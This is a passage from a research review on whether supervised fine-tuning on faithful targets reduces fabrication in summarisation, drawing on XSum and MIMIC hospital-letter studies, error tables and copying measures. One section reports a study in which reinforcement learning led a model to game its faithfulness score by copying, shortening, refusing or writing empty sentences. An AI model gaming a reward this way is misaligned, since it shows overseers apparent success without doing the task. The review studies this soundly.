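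On a checker that tests each grammatical link in a summary for entailment, the scores were 0.420 with the full set, 0.413 with the random subset and 0.447 with the filtered set, so filtering clearly mattered on this measure. The random subset produced about three-quarters of the filtered set's improvement on one of the other two checkers and almost all of it on the other.

Guo and colleagues take this as further evidence that too much bad training data is harmful. But a random subset contains the same proportion of bad targets as the full set, so cleaner data can't explain the result. A more likely explanation is that the smaller dataset meant fewer training steps, so the model had less time to learn the patterns in the data. Wan and Bansal saw BART's sentence errors rise by 8 points during fine-tuning on XSum. If fewer steps do explain the result, stopping training earlier would also provide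 some of the benefit that papers attribute to filtering.

Training on less data lowered ROUGE-2, which measures content overlap by counting shared pairs of words, from 21.8 with the full set to 20.3 with the random subset and 21.5 with the filtered set. Filtering therefore avoided most of the loss seen with the random subset.

*Hallucinated but Factual!* (2021) supports the view that data quality matters in its own right. Its experiment split XSum into about 50,000 clean and 150,000 possibly faulty examples, then varied the mix in a training set of fixed size. As the share of faulty examples rose, the proportion of names in the summaries that were factual fell, while ROUGE rose. Factuality fell even though the measure gave credit for true names that were missing from the source. The rise in ROUGE is a reason not to worry much if it drops slightly after cleaning.

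Filters also miss errors. Names are easy to check, but a summary can use only names from the article and still say that the wrong person won. All three of Guo and colleagues' checkers were generally weakest on errors in how parts of a text relate to each other, such as one event causing another. When Flores and Cohan tried GPT-4 as a checker, it sometimes failed to flag dates in the Cochrane targets that were missing from the source. If researchers use the same checker to filter the data and to score the model, as Guo and colleagues did, the score will miss the same kinds of errors as the filter. Guo and colleagues had no human evaluation to catch them.

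Researchers still usually deal with unreliable measures of factual consistency by combining several. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, found that single measures are unreliable but that a combination catches a wider range of errors. They discard cases on which the measures strongly disagree. They use the scores for preference training, but the same approach could select targets for SFT.

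### Targets written by other models

Training sets built today often contain summaries written by language models, partly because readers tend to prefer them to the old reference summaries. This removes the original cause of XSum's problem, which was that it used the opening sentences of BBC articles as summaries, though journalists had not written them to summarise the remaining paragraphs. A model asked to summarise those paragraphs can add information only from its stored knowledge, but the targets now contain that model's own errors.

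The rate of such errors depends strongly on the model. For *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, GPT-4o checked summaries that four small open models wrote of articles from XSum and CNN/Daily Mail and of chat conversations from a dataset called SAMSum. It found errors in these percentages of the summaries by the weakest and the strongest model:

| Model | XSum | CNN/Daily Mail | SAMSum |
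|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 70 | 64 | 83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25 | 17 | 30 |

The larger model's summaries of XSum articles look far cleaner than the journalists' 77 per cent, although the two figures come from different judges with different rules. The faults were also smaller. When GPT-4o found an error in one of the larger model's XSum summaries, it marked 12 per cent of the tokens on average. Even so, about 43 per cent of all 111,897 summaries in the dataset contained marked text.

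It is unclear whether filtering out unfaithful examples still helps. The baseline in this study was a model fine-tuned only on summaries in which GPT-4o had found no errors. The study compared this baseline with ways of also training on the marked errors, but that comparison doesn't measure the effect of the filtering itself.

Filtering model-written summaries probably has fewer drawbacks than filtering XSum's original ones. A journalist's sentence that fails the check has no replacement, but a developer can ask a model for another summary of the same article, so the dataset need not shrink or lose the articles that are hard to summarise. The possible benefit is also smaller when the model writes good summaries. If GPT-4o's judgements of the larger Llama model are correct, filtering that model's XSum summaries can remove errors from at most a quarter of the targets. The checker is still a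 limit, because errors that GPT-4o misses stay in the data and one of the study's three faithfulness measures also uses GPT-4o.

More recent models also leave less for SFT to improve. *TrueBrief* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) compared four Qwen2.5 models before and after SFT on summaries. The automatic faithfulness score rose from 0.72 to 0.73 for the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters), from 0.95 to 0.96 for the largest (7 billion), and by 0.02 and 0.03 for the two in between. These gains are over the same model without fine-tuning, a comparison in which FactPEGASUS's corrected targets had shown no improvement in sentence errors. However, they are small compared with the 0.23 gap between the smallest and largest models before SFT.

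## What did the experiments on hospital notes find?

Experiments on hospital notes come closest to directly testing whether training on source-faithful examples reduces fabrication. In one of them, a model trained on 100 summaries that people had cleaned by hand made 40 per cent fewer errors than the same model trained on the doctors' originals. The test was small, though. A later study found that fine-tuning on doctors' originals nearly doubled the errors of an ordinary assistant, so cleaning may mostly undo harm that fine-tuning itself causes.

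### Why doctors write what the notes lack

Most of this research uses MIMIC, a collection of anonymised records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. When a patient leaves, a doctor there writes a discharge summary. Its Brief Hospital Course section explains to other clinicians what happened during the stay, and its Discharge Instructions section is a letter to the patient in plain language. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) used the hospital course as the source and the letter as the target summary. Across about 100,000 such pairs, the source averages 552 words and the letter 113.

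Two sixth-year medical students checked 100 of the letters against their sources. They marked the shortest span that made a statement wrong or unsupported, but did not mark general advice, such as taking medicines as prescribed. They worked separately, then discussed their differences and agreed on 286 errors, nearly three per letter. Of these, 271 were fabrications and 15 were contradictions.

Few of the 286 were mistakes by the doctors. Hegselmann and colleagues explain that a doctor may know something nobody wrote down, may have read another part of the record, or may have changed the plan just before the patient left. For example, if the doctor raises a dose on the last morning, the letter will give a new dose that the hospital course may not mention.

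Even when the source includes the rest of the patient's record, it does not support everything in a discharge summary. Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026), in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, split the complete discharge summaries of 200 patients into 33,522 facts and looked for each one in the patient's earlier notes. They found support for only 18.8 per cent. The rest could include decisions made at discharge, conversations with the patient, follow-up plans and the doctor's conclusions from the case as a whole. Their checker, a language model, counted a fact as supported only if a single stretch of notes supported every detail. A conclusion drawn from several notes would often fail this test, so 18.8 per cent probably understates how much a careful reader could have worked out.

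When Dua and colleagues prompted two 70-billion-parameter models to summarise the same notes, the notes supported about 65 per cent of the facts in the models' summaries. The doctors' summaries had a similar number of supported facts but were much longer, at about 168 facts each against 52 and 60 for the models, and nearly all the extra facts lacked support in the notes. A model fine-tuned to imitate the doctors would learn to write summaries that it mostly can't derive from the notes.

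Even the Brief Hospital Course contains statements that the notes do not support. In *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization*, Adams, Shing and colleagues (2022) compared about a million sentences from this part of the summary with the notes written during the stay, and classed 59 per cent as unsupported. A patient letter can therefore be faithful to the hospital course and still contain statements that cannot be traced to the original notes.

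### Cleaning 100 letters by hand

Hegselmann and colleagues made a cleaned copy of the 100 letters by deleting each error the students had marked or replacing it with a useful fact from the hospital course. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 70B separately on the original and cleaned letters using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights while leaving the original weights unchanged.

Both versions wrote letters for the same 20 new hospital courses. GPT-4 wrote letters for them too, with five original examples in its prompt, with five cleaned examples, or with none. The same two students marked the errors in all 100 letters, which were in shuffled order to hide which model had written each one. The averages per letter were:

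| Model | Examples | Errors | Missing key facts | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, fine-tuned | 100 original | 2.60 | 3.77 | 98 |
| Llama 2 70B, fine-tuned | 100 cleaned | 1.55 | 3.73 | 96 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 5 original | 0.70 | 0.93 | 151 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 5 cleaned | 0.40 | 0.97 | 159 |
| GPT-4, prompted | None | 0.45 | 0.82 | 165 |

Both Llama versions left out many key facts, but they omitted about the same number and wrote letters of about the same length, so the version trained on cleaned letters did not avoid errors by saying less. It also used more medical jargon, with 1.68 terms per letter against 1.05 for the other version.

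One example uses an invented patient with heart failure, pneumonia and diabetes. According to the notes on her hospital stay, a doctor had suggested increasing her metformin, a diabetes drug, but the notes give no dose. The model trained on original letters wrote that she should take 1000 mg twice a day, while the one trained on cleaned letters wrote that she should see her doctor about her diabetes medicines. Both wrongly wrote that she should keep taking antibiotics at home.

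The errors fell mainly in two categories. The table gives total counts, with the doctors' 100 letters for comparison.

| Type of error | Doctors, 100 letters | Llama, original data, 20 letters | Llama, cleaned data, 20 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported condition | 52 | 16 | 7 |
| Unsupported medication | 34 | 9 | 1 |
| Unsupported procedure | 19 | 2 | 2 |
| Unsupported time | 35 | 1 | 1 |
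| Unsupported location | 29 | 4 | 5 |
| Unsupported name or number | 25 | 6 | 1 |
| Other unsupported wording | 77 | 11 | 10 |
| Contradiction | 15 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 286 | 52 | 31 |

Conditions and medications account for 17 of the 21 errors that disappeared. These are the most important errors to remove, since a patient might act on an invented diagnosis or dose. Contradictions went from 3 to 4, too few to show a change. Only 15 of the errors in the training letters were contradictions, so cleaning the letters could teach the model little about avoiding them. The pattern was similar on XSum, where models misused information from the articles far more often than the journalists whose sentences they imitated did.

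The Llama model trained on the original letters made 2.60 errors per letter, close to the 2.86 in the originals, as one would expect if it imitates its training data, errors included. Imitation can't explain the 1.55 errors per letter that remained after training on cleaned data. Some of those may come from tendencies Llama had before fine-tuning, which 100 examples were too few to change, and some from misreading the source.

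### Could the difference be chance?

The averages come from only 20 letters per model, and the number of errors varied widely from letter to letter. The standard deviations were 2.39 for the version trained on original letters and 1.99 for the other. If the two sets of letters were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{2.39^2 + 1.99^2}{20}} \approx 0.70$$

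The difference of 1.05 errors is about 1.5 times its standard error. If cleaning had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in seven. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction runs from about −0.4 (a slight increase in errors) to 2.5.

The two sets were not independent, because both versions wrote about the same 20 patients. A complicated hospital course probably gives both versions more opportunities to go wrong, and comparing them patient by patient would remove this shared variation. If *r* is the correlation between the two versions' error counts, the standard error becomes

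$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{2.39^2 + 1.99^2 - 2r(2.39)(1.99)}{20}}$$

With *r* = 0.3, the difference is 1.8 standard errors. With *r* = 0.5, it is 2.1, just past the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hegselmann and colleagues do not report the differences for individual patients, but they released the marked letters, so anyone with access to MIMIC could calculate them.

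These calculations leave out other sources of error. Each Llama result comes from one fine-tuned model, and a second training run on the same letters might have given a different count. The marking was also uncertain. Before their discussion, the two students had both found only 59 per cent of the errors they finally agreed on in the models' letters. Their marks had also guided the cleaning, so the model learned to avoid the kinds of errors these two people notice.

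The result is still more convincing than a difference of 1.5 standard errors would be on its own, because there was good reason to expect it and because most of the reduction was in kinds of fabrication that were common in the training letters. The size of the effect is very uncertain.

### Correcting the targets automatically

Cleaning by hand is slow. Each student spent 30 hours marking the 100 letters and another 6 in discussions. Two years earlier, Adams and colleagues had tried to use a program to correct a far larger training set. Each target was a Brief Hospital Course, and its source was all the notes from that stay. Sources averaged about 7,500 tokens and targets 370.

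The researchers needed examples of unsupported sentences paired with corrected versions, but none existed, so they took sentences that the notes did support and made corrupted copies, mostly by swapping in other medical terms. They trained a model to turn each corrupted copy back into the original using the relevant notes, then ran it on the 595,300 real sentences that lacked support. The model wrote ten revisions of each sentence, and a scoring rule picked one that the notes supported well. In one example, the doctor had written that a patient received two cough medicines that the notes did not mention. The revision removed the medicines, kept the mention of her cough, and added that she was on BiPAP, a breathing aid that did appear in the notes.

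Adams and colleagues then trained Longformer, a summarisation model for long documents, on different versions of the data. The table shows what percentage of the medical terms in its summaries were missing from the source, what percentage of its sentences an entailment model judged to be supported, and what percentage of the supported terms in the doctors' text its summaries included.

| Training targets | Missing terms | Supported sentences | Supported terms included |
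|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.8 | 48.4 | 48.2 |
| Loss truncation | 36.3 | 51.7 | 47.4 |
| Poorly supported examples removed | 18.4 | 61.6 | 46.9 |
| Revised, close to the notes' wording | 3.8 | 83.7 | 54.0 |
| Revised, more freely worded | 5.6 | 76.3 | 57.1 |

Revising the targets worked much better than removing examples, and the resulting summaries also covered more of what the doctors had included. Loss truncation hardly changed the share of missing terms, similar to its effect on XSum.

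The automatic scores probably overstate the benefit of the revised data, because the program that chose which target sentences to revise matched terms the same way the evaluation did. An experienced clinician also rated summaries of ten cases on a scale of 1 to 5. Average consistency with the notes was 1.5 after training on the original targets, 3.2 after removing examples, and 3.5 with the freely worded revisions. These ratings support cleaning the data but show little advantage for revising targets over removing examples. Coherence fell from 3.5 to 2.7 with the revised targets, perhaps because the program rewrote each sentence without considering the others.

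### Compared with leaving the model alone

These results compare one fine-tuned model with another. Longformer needed fine-tuning to summarise at all, and Hegselmann and colleagues used a version of Llama 2 that had only been pre-trained. Neither experiment shows how a model already trained as an assistant would have performed without further fine-tuning.

The GPT-4 results are indirect evidence, because the model was given examples in a prompt and was not fine-tuned. Over the 20 letters, GPT-4 made 9 errors with no examples, 14 with the doctors' original letters as examples and 8 with cleaned versions. The original letters seem to have made it slightly worse, and cleaning them seems to have removed that effect. With so few errors, the differences could easily be chance.

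Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, included the missing baseline. They used the same task and test set as Hegselmann and colleagues, but started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained as an assistant. They gave one version only a prompt, fine-tuned another on uncleaned doctors' letters, and put a third through preference training. Two clinicians marked the errors without knowing which system had written each summary. They also rated relevance from 1 to 5, based on how many of the key points a summary included.

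| System | Fabrications | Contradictions | Total errors | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, prompted | 21 | 8 | 29 | 3.23 |
| Llama, SFT on doctors' letters | 50 | 7 | 57 | 3.03 |
| Llama, preference training | 7 | 8 | 15 | 3.90 |
| GPT-5, prompted | not broken down | not broken down | 36 | 4.08 |

Supervised fine-tuning more than doubled the number of fabrications and left contradictions almost unchanged. Unsupported conditions rose from 8 to 15, procedures from 2 to 11 and medications from 1 to 8. Relevance fell slightly, so the extra errors did not come from covering more of the source. The fine-tuned model's fluency rating rose from 4.05 to 4.53, and its coherence rating rose from 3.83 to 4.43. It had learned to imitate doctors' letters, including how they confidently mention things that only the doctor could know.

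The clinicians probably marked 20 summaries per system, though Seethakantha and colleagues do not report the number. The test set has 20 hospital courses, and each average rating is consistent with 40 ratings, or two clinicians each rating 20 summaries. If so, summaries averaged 1.45 errors with prompting, 2.85 after SFT and 0.75 after preference training.

The error counts are also reported without standard deviations. For the two Llama versions in the earlier study, the variance was about 2.3 times the mean, because errors clustered in certain letters. With the same clustering here, the increase from 29 to 57 would be about two standard errors, since the standard error of the difference would be about √(2.3 × 86) ≈ 14. The fall from 29 to 15 would be only about 1.4 standard errors. The evidence that SFT on uncleaned letters does harm is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence that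 preference training improves on the original assistant.

For each preference-training pair, a detector flagged suspect passages in a summary and the model revised them. The revised summary was the preferred one. The best results came from pairs made with MedCat, a program that identifies medical terms and can flag those in the summary that the source lacks. MedCat was a poor detector when Hegselmann and colleagues tested it on model-written letters. Only 3 per cent of its flags were correct, and it caught 20 per cent of the errors. It may still have helped by pushing the model towards terms that appear in the source. But it checks only whether a term is present, so it would miss a summary that used the source's terms to say something wrong. This may be why contradictions stayed at 8.

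The method also halved the errors of a smaller Llama model, from 26 to 13. Gemma-3-4B's errors fell from 15 to 13. One clinician marked the errors for these two models.

GPT-5 made 36 errors, but its relevance rating was much higher than the 8-billion-parameter model's, so it probably stated more facts. The raw error count doesn't adjust for this, so it doesn't show that GPT-5 is the worse summariser. Error counts from the two studies aren't comparable either. GPT-4 made only 9 errors in the earlier study with nearly the same prompt, and GPT-5 is unlikely to fabricate four times as much as GPT-4. The clinicians in the later study may well have been stricter.

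A fine-tuned model can score higher on overall quality even if it fabricates more, because a well-organised note in the expected style can earn a high rating despite an invented detail. *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes* compared prompting with supervised fine-tuning for German-language discharge notes, using records from a Swiss hospital. A fine-tuned Mixtral 8×7B performed best overall, ahead of larger models that were not fine-tuned. The evaluation included blinded ratings by physicians, who often disagreed with one another.

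Automatic scores can also favour the wrong model. In Hegselmann and colleagues' study, an older model fine-tuned on about 21,000 uncleaned letters scored 28.9 on ROUGE-L, while GPT-4 without examples scored 22.3. Yet the two students rated GPT-4 higher on every aspect of quality, including consistency with the source. Dua and colleagues found a likely reason. For both of their models, ROUGE-L correlated more strongly with agreement on facts that the notes did not support (0.49 and 0.42) than with agreement on facts that they did (0.10 and 0.21). A hospital that used ROUGE to choose a model could therefore pick one that fabricates more.

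### Does SFT on cleaned targets beat no SFT?

The two studies of patient letters are compatible. Hegselmann and colleagues found fewer errors after SFT on cleaned letters than on uncleaned ones, and Seethakantha and colleagues found more errors after SFT on uncleaned letters than with no SFT. Neither study compared SFT on cleaned letters with no SFT for the same assistant. If cleaning had reduced the later study's 57 errors by the same 40 per cent as in the earlier study, about 34 would have remained, slightly more than the 29 the assistant made with a prompt alone. This is only a rough illustration, because the models differed and the training sets may have too.

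*Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) came closest to making this comparison. The researchers also used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but to write Brief Hospital Courses from patients' notes. The model wrote eight summaries for each set of notes, and a smaller model checked every claim against the patient's record. The researchers kept 1,513 pairs, each with one well-supported and one poorly supported summary. They used the pairs for preference training and, for comparison, fine-tuned a copy of the model on the well-supported summaries alone.

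They tested the models on 120 sets of notes from 20 new patients. The table gives the percentage of claims that each of two checkers labelled "Not Supported".

| Training | Checker used to select the summaries | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 | 11.6 |
| SFT on well-supported summaries | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| Preference training | 1.9 | 6.4 |

SFT barely helped. On the eight patients the researchers used to choose settings, it did slightly worse than no training, at 11.8 per cent against 10.4 per cent on the first checker.

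However, "Not Supported" in this study means that the record contradicts the claim. "Not Addressed" is the label for claims that the record neither establishes nor contradicts, which is the usual form of fabrication, and Liu, Ni and colleagues do not report its rate for the SFT model. Their result agrees with the other two studies, in which SFT hardly changed the number of contradictions. It does not show whether SFT on grounded examples would make a modern assistant fabricate less than it does with a prompt alone.

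By the first checker's count, the selected summaries averaged about 0.5 contradictions each, against about 2.2 for summaries picked at random, so imitating them should have produced a clearer improvement. One possible reason it didn't is that the checker was unreliable. Even the contradictions it flagged with the most confidence were real only about 29 per cent of the time. The model had also written the selected summaries itself, so training on them may have changed its behaviour very little. And contradictions often come from misreading one patient's notes, which a model may not learn to avoid by imitating correct summaries of other patients.

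## Are the summaries more faithful, or only more copied and shorter?

A model can make fewer errors without getting better at checking claims against the source. The source almost always supports a sentence copied from it, and a shorter summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. In Hegselmann and colleagues' experiment, brevity did not explain the lower error count after training on cleaned letters, but copying might explain part of it. The model also used more medical jargon after this training, as one would expect if it took more of its wording from the hospital course.

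### Measuring copying

The simplest measure of copying is the share of a summary's word sequences, such as pairs or triples of words, that also appear in the source. Many papers use two related measures, which Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, write as

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{f} |f| \qquad \text{density} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{f} |f|^2$$

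|A| is the length of the text in words, and each *f* is a run of words copied from the source. Coverage is the share of words that belong to a copied run. Density gives long runs more weight, so it separates whole copied sentences from scattered shared words. Here are both measures for four summaries of the news item from earlier ("The Eiffel Tower closed to visitors on Tuesday after a lift failed. The operator expects to reopen it on Thursday."):

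| Summary | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower closed to visitors on Tuesday after a lift failed. | 1.00 | 12.0 |
| A broken lift shut the Eiffel Tower on Tuesday. | 0.78 | 1.7 |
| The Eiffel Tower, completed in 1889, closed on Tuesday. | 0.67 | 1.6 |
| The Eiffel Tower closed on Tuesday. | 1.00 | 3.3 |

The second summary is as faithful as the first but copies much less. The fourth is the third with its three fabricated words deleted, which raised coverage from 0.67 to 1. Cleaning a training set therefore tends to raise the coverage of its target summaries, and a model trained on them will seem to copy more even if it has only stopped adding fabricated dates.

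More copying can also cut errors without any such improvement. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, used human labels on answers that language models had written from supplied passages. The passages failed to support 12.2 per cent of the sentences the models had worded themselves, but only 1.9 per cent of the copied ones. If a model copies a share ρ of its sentences, its percentage of unsupported sentences is

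$$U = 12.2 - 10.3\rho$$

If a model copied 20 per cent of its sentences, 10.1 per cent of all its sentences would be unsupported. If it copied 60 per cent, 6.0 per cent would be unsupported. That 40 per cent reduction is as large as the one in the hospital experiment, yet the sentences the model words itself would be just as unreliable as before.

Shortening summaries can also improve their scores without making each claim more reliable. In the earlier example of a model whose claims each have a 96 per cent chance of being supported, cutting its summaries from fifty claims to ten would raise the share of summaries without errors from 13 to 66 per cent. Counting errors per claim corrects for this, but perhaps not fully. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) found that the final part of a summary was the least faithful for nearly all the models it tested, so a model that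 stops earlier may also make fewer errors per claim.

### Comparing systems that copy equally

*FEQA* (2020) reported that factual errors become more frequent as models write more abstractive sentences, meaning sentences that reword the source. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) built a control for this in *Faithful or Extractive?*. They split the training pairs in the Gigaword headline dataset into four groups by coverage and fine-tuned a copy of BART on each group. Crowd workers then judged the headlines that each copy wrote for 200 articles.

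| Training data | Coverage of output (%) | Judged faithful (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter with least copying | 50.3 | 71.8 |
| Second quarter | 60.6 | 79.5 |
| Third quarter | 73.6 | 86.7 |
| Quarter with most copying | 86.9 | 89.2 |
| All data | 76.1 | 83.3 |
| All data, loss truncation | 79.6 | 87.2 |

The four quarter models form a curve that shows how faithful summaries become when a developer only chooses targets that copy more. A method improves faithfulness beyond copying if it lands above that curve. Loss truncation beat ordinary training by 3.8 points but fell slightly below the curve, since a straight line between the third and fourth quarter models gives 87.8 per cent at the same coverage. Leaving unsupported words out of the loss beat the curve on a second dataset, of how-to articles, but not on Gigaword.

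Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement from such methods comes from copying. Their Gigaword figures don't quite support this. Loss truncation improved faithfulness by 3.8 points over ordinary training, but moving along the curve from ordinary training's coverage to loss truncation's would add only about 0.6 points. The rest of the gain is there because ordinary training started well below the curve. With 200 articles per system, chance could account for differences of a point or two.

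The control also partly cleans the training data. A headline with high coverage has few words that the article lacks, so choosing such headlines removes many of the targets with invented names and dates. A method that only matches the curve may therefore still have reduced fabrication by making the training data more faithful.

Ladhak and colleagues did get above the curve with a system that chose among headlines. Each quarter model wrote a headline, and a checker trained on the crowd's judgements picked the least copied one that it classed as faithful. People judged 84.2 per cent of the chosen headlines faithful, about 2.5 points above the curve at their coverage of 64.6 per cent.

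Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, avoided mixing copying with the choice of data. They changed how much a trained model copies as it writes, by multiplying a summary's probability by a discount for each copied run:

$$\lambda_h(|f|) = 2^{-|f|^2/h^2}$$

With *h* = 4, the discount halves the probability when four words in a row are copied and cuts it to a sixteenth when eight are. Inverting the discount rewards copying instead. The researchers used four versions of BART to produce summaries at several levels of copying and had people judge 10,200 of them. They also scored each set for abstractiveness, which is high when few of a summary's word sequences come from the source.

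People judged 91.2 per cent of summaries from the model trained on CNN/Daily Mail to be faithful, compared with 45.3 per cent from the model trained on XSum, but the first model also copied far more. If both models are compared at 50 per cent abstractiveness, the trend lines put faithfulness at 84.4 and 56.7 per cent, so about three-fifths of the gap remains. This is consistent with the idea that models trained on XSum learn to fabricate from its reference summaries, though the two datasets also differ in other ways.

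Dreyer and colleagues made a closer comparison on Multi-News, where each target summarises several articles. They trained one model on the first 800 words of the sources and another on the first 500, with the same targets, so the 500-word model's sources supported less of each target. At equal abstractiveness, 68.9 per cent of the 800-word model's summaries were faithful, compared with 64.4 per cent of the 500-word model's. The 500-word model also received shorter inputs at test time, so training may not explain the whole difference. Even so, this is fairly good evidence that better-supported targets make summaries more faithful, and not only by encouraging copying.

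Dreyer and colleagues also propose a single score that gives faithfulness twice the weight of abstractiveness. This score can rise even when a model becomes much less faithful. The CNN/Daily Mail model scored 66.7 with its normal settings and 74.7 when the discount forced it to paraphrase heavily, although its share of unfaithful summaries rose from 8.8 to 23.3 per cent. A hospital would want to see faithfulness and abstractiveness reported separately.

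### Current models

Models newer than BART (2019) show the same pattern. Without any training, *BLooP* (2026) makes a model more likely to write word pairs that occur in the source. The summaries became more faithful by both human ratings and automatic scores. On CNN/Daily Mail, Llama's summaries also used only half as many of the words that appear in the human summaries but not in the source as they did without BLooP.

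Pham and colleagues gave a current model, Qwen3.5-9B, an incentive to copy. They used reinforcement learning to train it to answer questions from five retrieved passages. In this method, the model writes several answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Each answer's score was the share of its sentences that an automatic checker found supported. They also tried two common safeguards, and preference training on pairs of answers ranked by the same score. The table gives percentages, except for length.

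| Training | Supported sentences | Copied words | Words per answer | Refusals | Match with reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| With penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| With penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 64.5 | 20.2 |
| Preference training | 94.6 | 53.4 | 56 | 1.7 | 41.8 |

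Judged by the first column alone, every method worked. Plain reinforcement learning nearly eliminated unsupported sentences, but the model copied most of its words and wrote a fifth as much. With a penalty for copying, the model refused most questions, and two-thirds of its sentences had so little content that the checker accepted them based on the question alone.

Supervised fine-tuning doesn't optimise a score that could be exploited in this way. It moves a model towards the amount of copying in the target summaries. But if a developer uses an automatic score to select those targets, the selection can favour copied and uninformative ones.

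Models can also improve without copying. Pham and colleagues changed the reward so that a sentence earned credit only if the passages supported it, the model had not copied it, and it said more than the question did. Across four models and five datasets, this cut the error rate among sentences in the model's own words by a median of 38 per cent, and answers contained 46 per cent more supported sentences of this kind. Human annotators confirmed the drop in errors.

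Long and colleagues, by contrast, treat copying as the remedy. Across six models' answers to 839 questions, more copying was associated with fewer hallucinations. They then used preference training to make models copy more. With 365 training examples, Llama-3-8B answered 92.8 per cent of questions correctly on a test whose documents contradict common knowledge, compared with 80.2 per cent for the best rival method. Readers can also find copied text in the source. Copying works well for a medication list, where doses don't need rewording, but much less well for a letter to a patient, which has to explain the hospital course in plain language.

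### Bias in automatic scores

Ladhak and colleagues found that scores from an entailment model and two other checkers rose with coverage. This alone does not prove a bias toward copying, since people also judged the more copied headlines more faithful. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) ran a better test. They took summaries in which people had found and corrected errors, and added a random sentence from the source to the uncorrected versions. On four of the six measures, the extra sentence often raised the score at least as much as the correction did. Averaging over sentences can produce this effect. A summary with one false sentence out of two scores 50 per cent, and adding a copied sentence raises the score to 67.

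Even adding phrases with no content, such as "the document discusses", raised scores by 0.10 to 0.15 on the same four measures, about as much as a real correction. Scores on two of the measures often fell when a sentence expressed the same meaning with a negation. Scores like these can favour a model that keeps the source's wording over one that paraphrases it correctly. This may partly explain why, in Adams and colleagues' work on hospital courses, revising targets to stay close to the notes' wording scored better than revising them more freely.

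A language model used as a judge is harder to fool this way, but its stored knowledge can affect its verdict. Ramprasad and Wallace gave GPT-4o-mini documents altered to contain a false claim, along with one summary that repeated the claim and another that corrected it. The judge scored the corrected summary higher in 3.1 per cent of cases, even though the document didn't support it. When the documents were accurate, it preferred an unsupported summary in only 0.2 per cent of cases. Such a judge may therefore be more likely to miss an unsupported detail if it is true, such as the Eiffel Tower's real completion date, than if it is invented.

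The bias can also make a judge reject a faithful answer. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) describes a passage that recommends sandpaper and motor oil for toothache. A model repeated the advice, as the task required, and GPT-4o marked the answer as incorrect partly because the advice was harmful. On 50 examples, GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.79, while people's agreement with each other was 0.90, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Newer models have a related weakness. When told to answer only from a passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower if the passage implausibly contradicted its prior knowledge than if the passage agreed with it. With hospital notes, a judge could accept a fabricated dose because it is the usual one.

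### FaithBench and the missing errors

In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on deliberately difficult cases. They chose 75 passages for which popular detectors often disagreed about the summaries, then had people label 750 summaries of those passages by ten language models. The labelers used "unwanted" for a contradiction or a false addition, "benign" for an addition that a reader would accept from general knowledge, and "questionable" for a case on which readers might differ.

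Most detectors in this study had a balanced accuracy near 50 per cent, which is what guessing would score. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on hallucinated summaries and on acceptable ones. The best detector reached 62.3 per cent. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* cites this result loosely, giving near 50 per cent as the accuracy of the best models rather than of most detectors. Separately, 40 to 48 per cent of the summaries by the four best language models contained an unwanted hallucination. This is the summarisers' error rate on passages chosen to be hard, so it does not estimate how often the models hallucinate in ordinary use.

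Balanced accuracy (BA, written as a fraction) determines how much of a real improvement a study can see. If a detector makes the same kinds of mistakes on both models' summaries, then

$$\text{measured difference} = (2\,\text{BA} - 1) \times \text{true difference}$$

A detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.62 would measure a true fall of 10 percentage points in hallucinated summaries as about 2.5 points, and one at 0.5 would measure no fall at all. When the measured improvement is small, the true one could therefore be larger. But if one model copies more, the detector's mistakes will probably differ between the two models, and the measured difference could be too large or even have the wrong sign.

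Detectors do better on less selective data. The best judge in the *Evolving Leaderboards* study averaged 77.4 per cent over four datasets, including FaithBench. Human-labelled examples also helped. On FaithBench, OpenAI's o3-mini reached at most 68.8 per cent without examples and 84.0 per cent when its prompt included nine other labelled summaries of the same article. The study left out benign and questionable cases, so its scores are not comparable with the 62.3 per cent above. Current models may judge better still. Researchers with a fixed set of test patients could do the same by having people label several summaries for each patient.

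### Reporting errors together with omissions, length and copying

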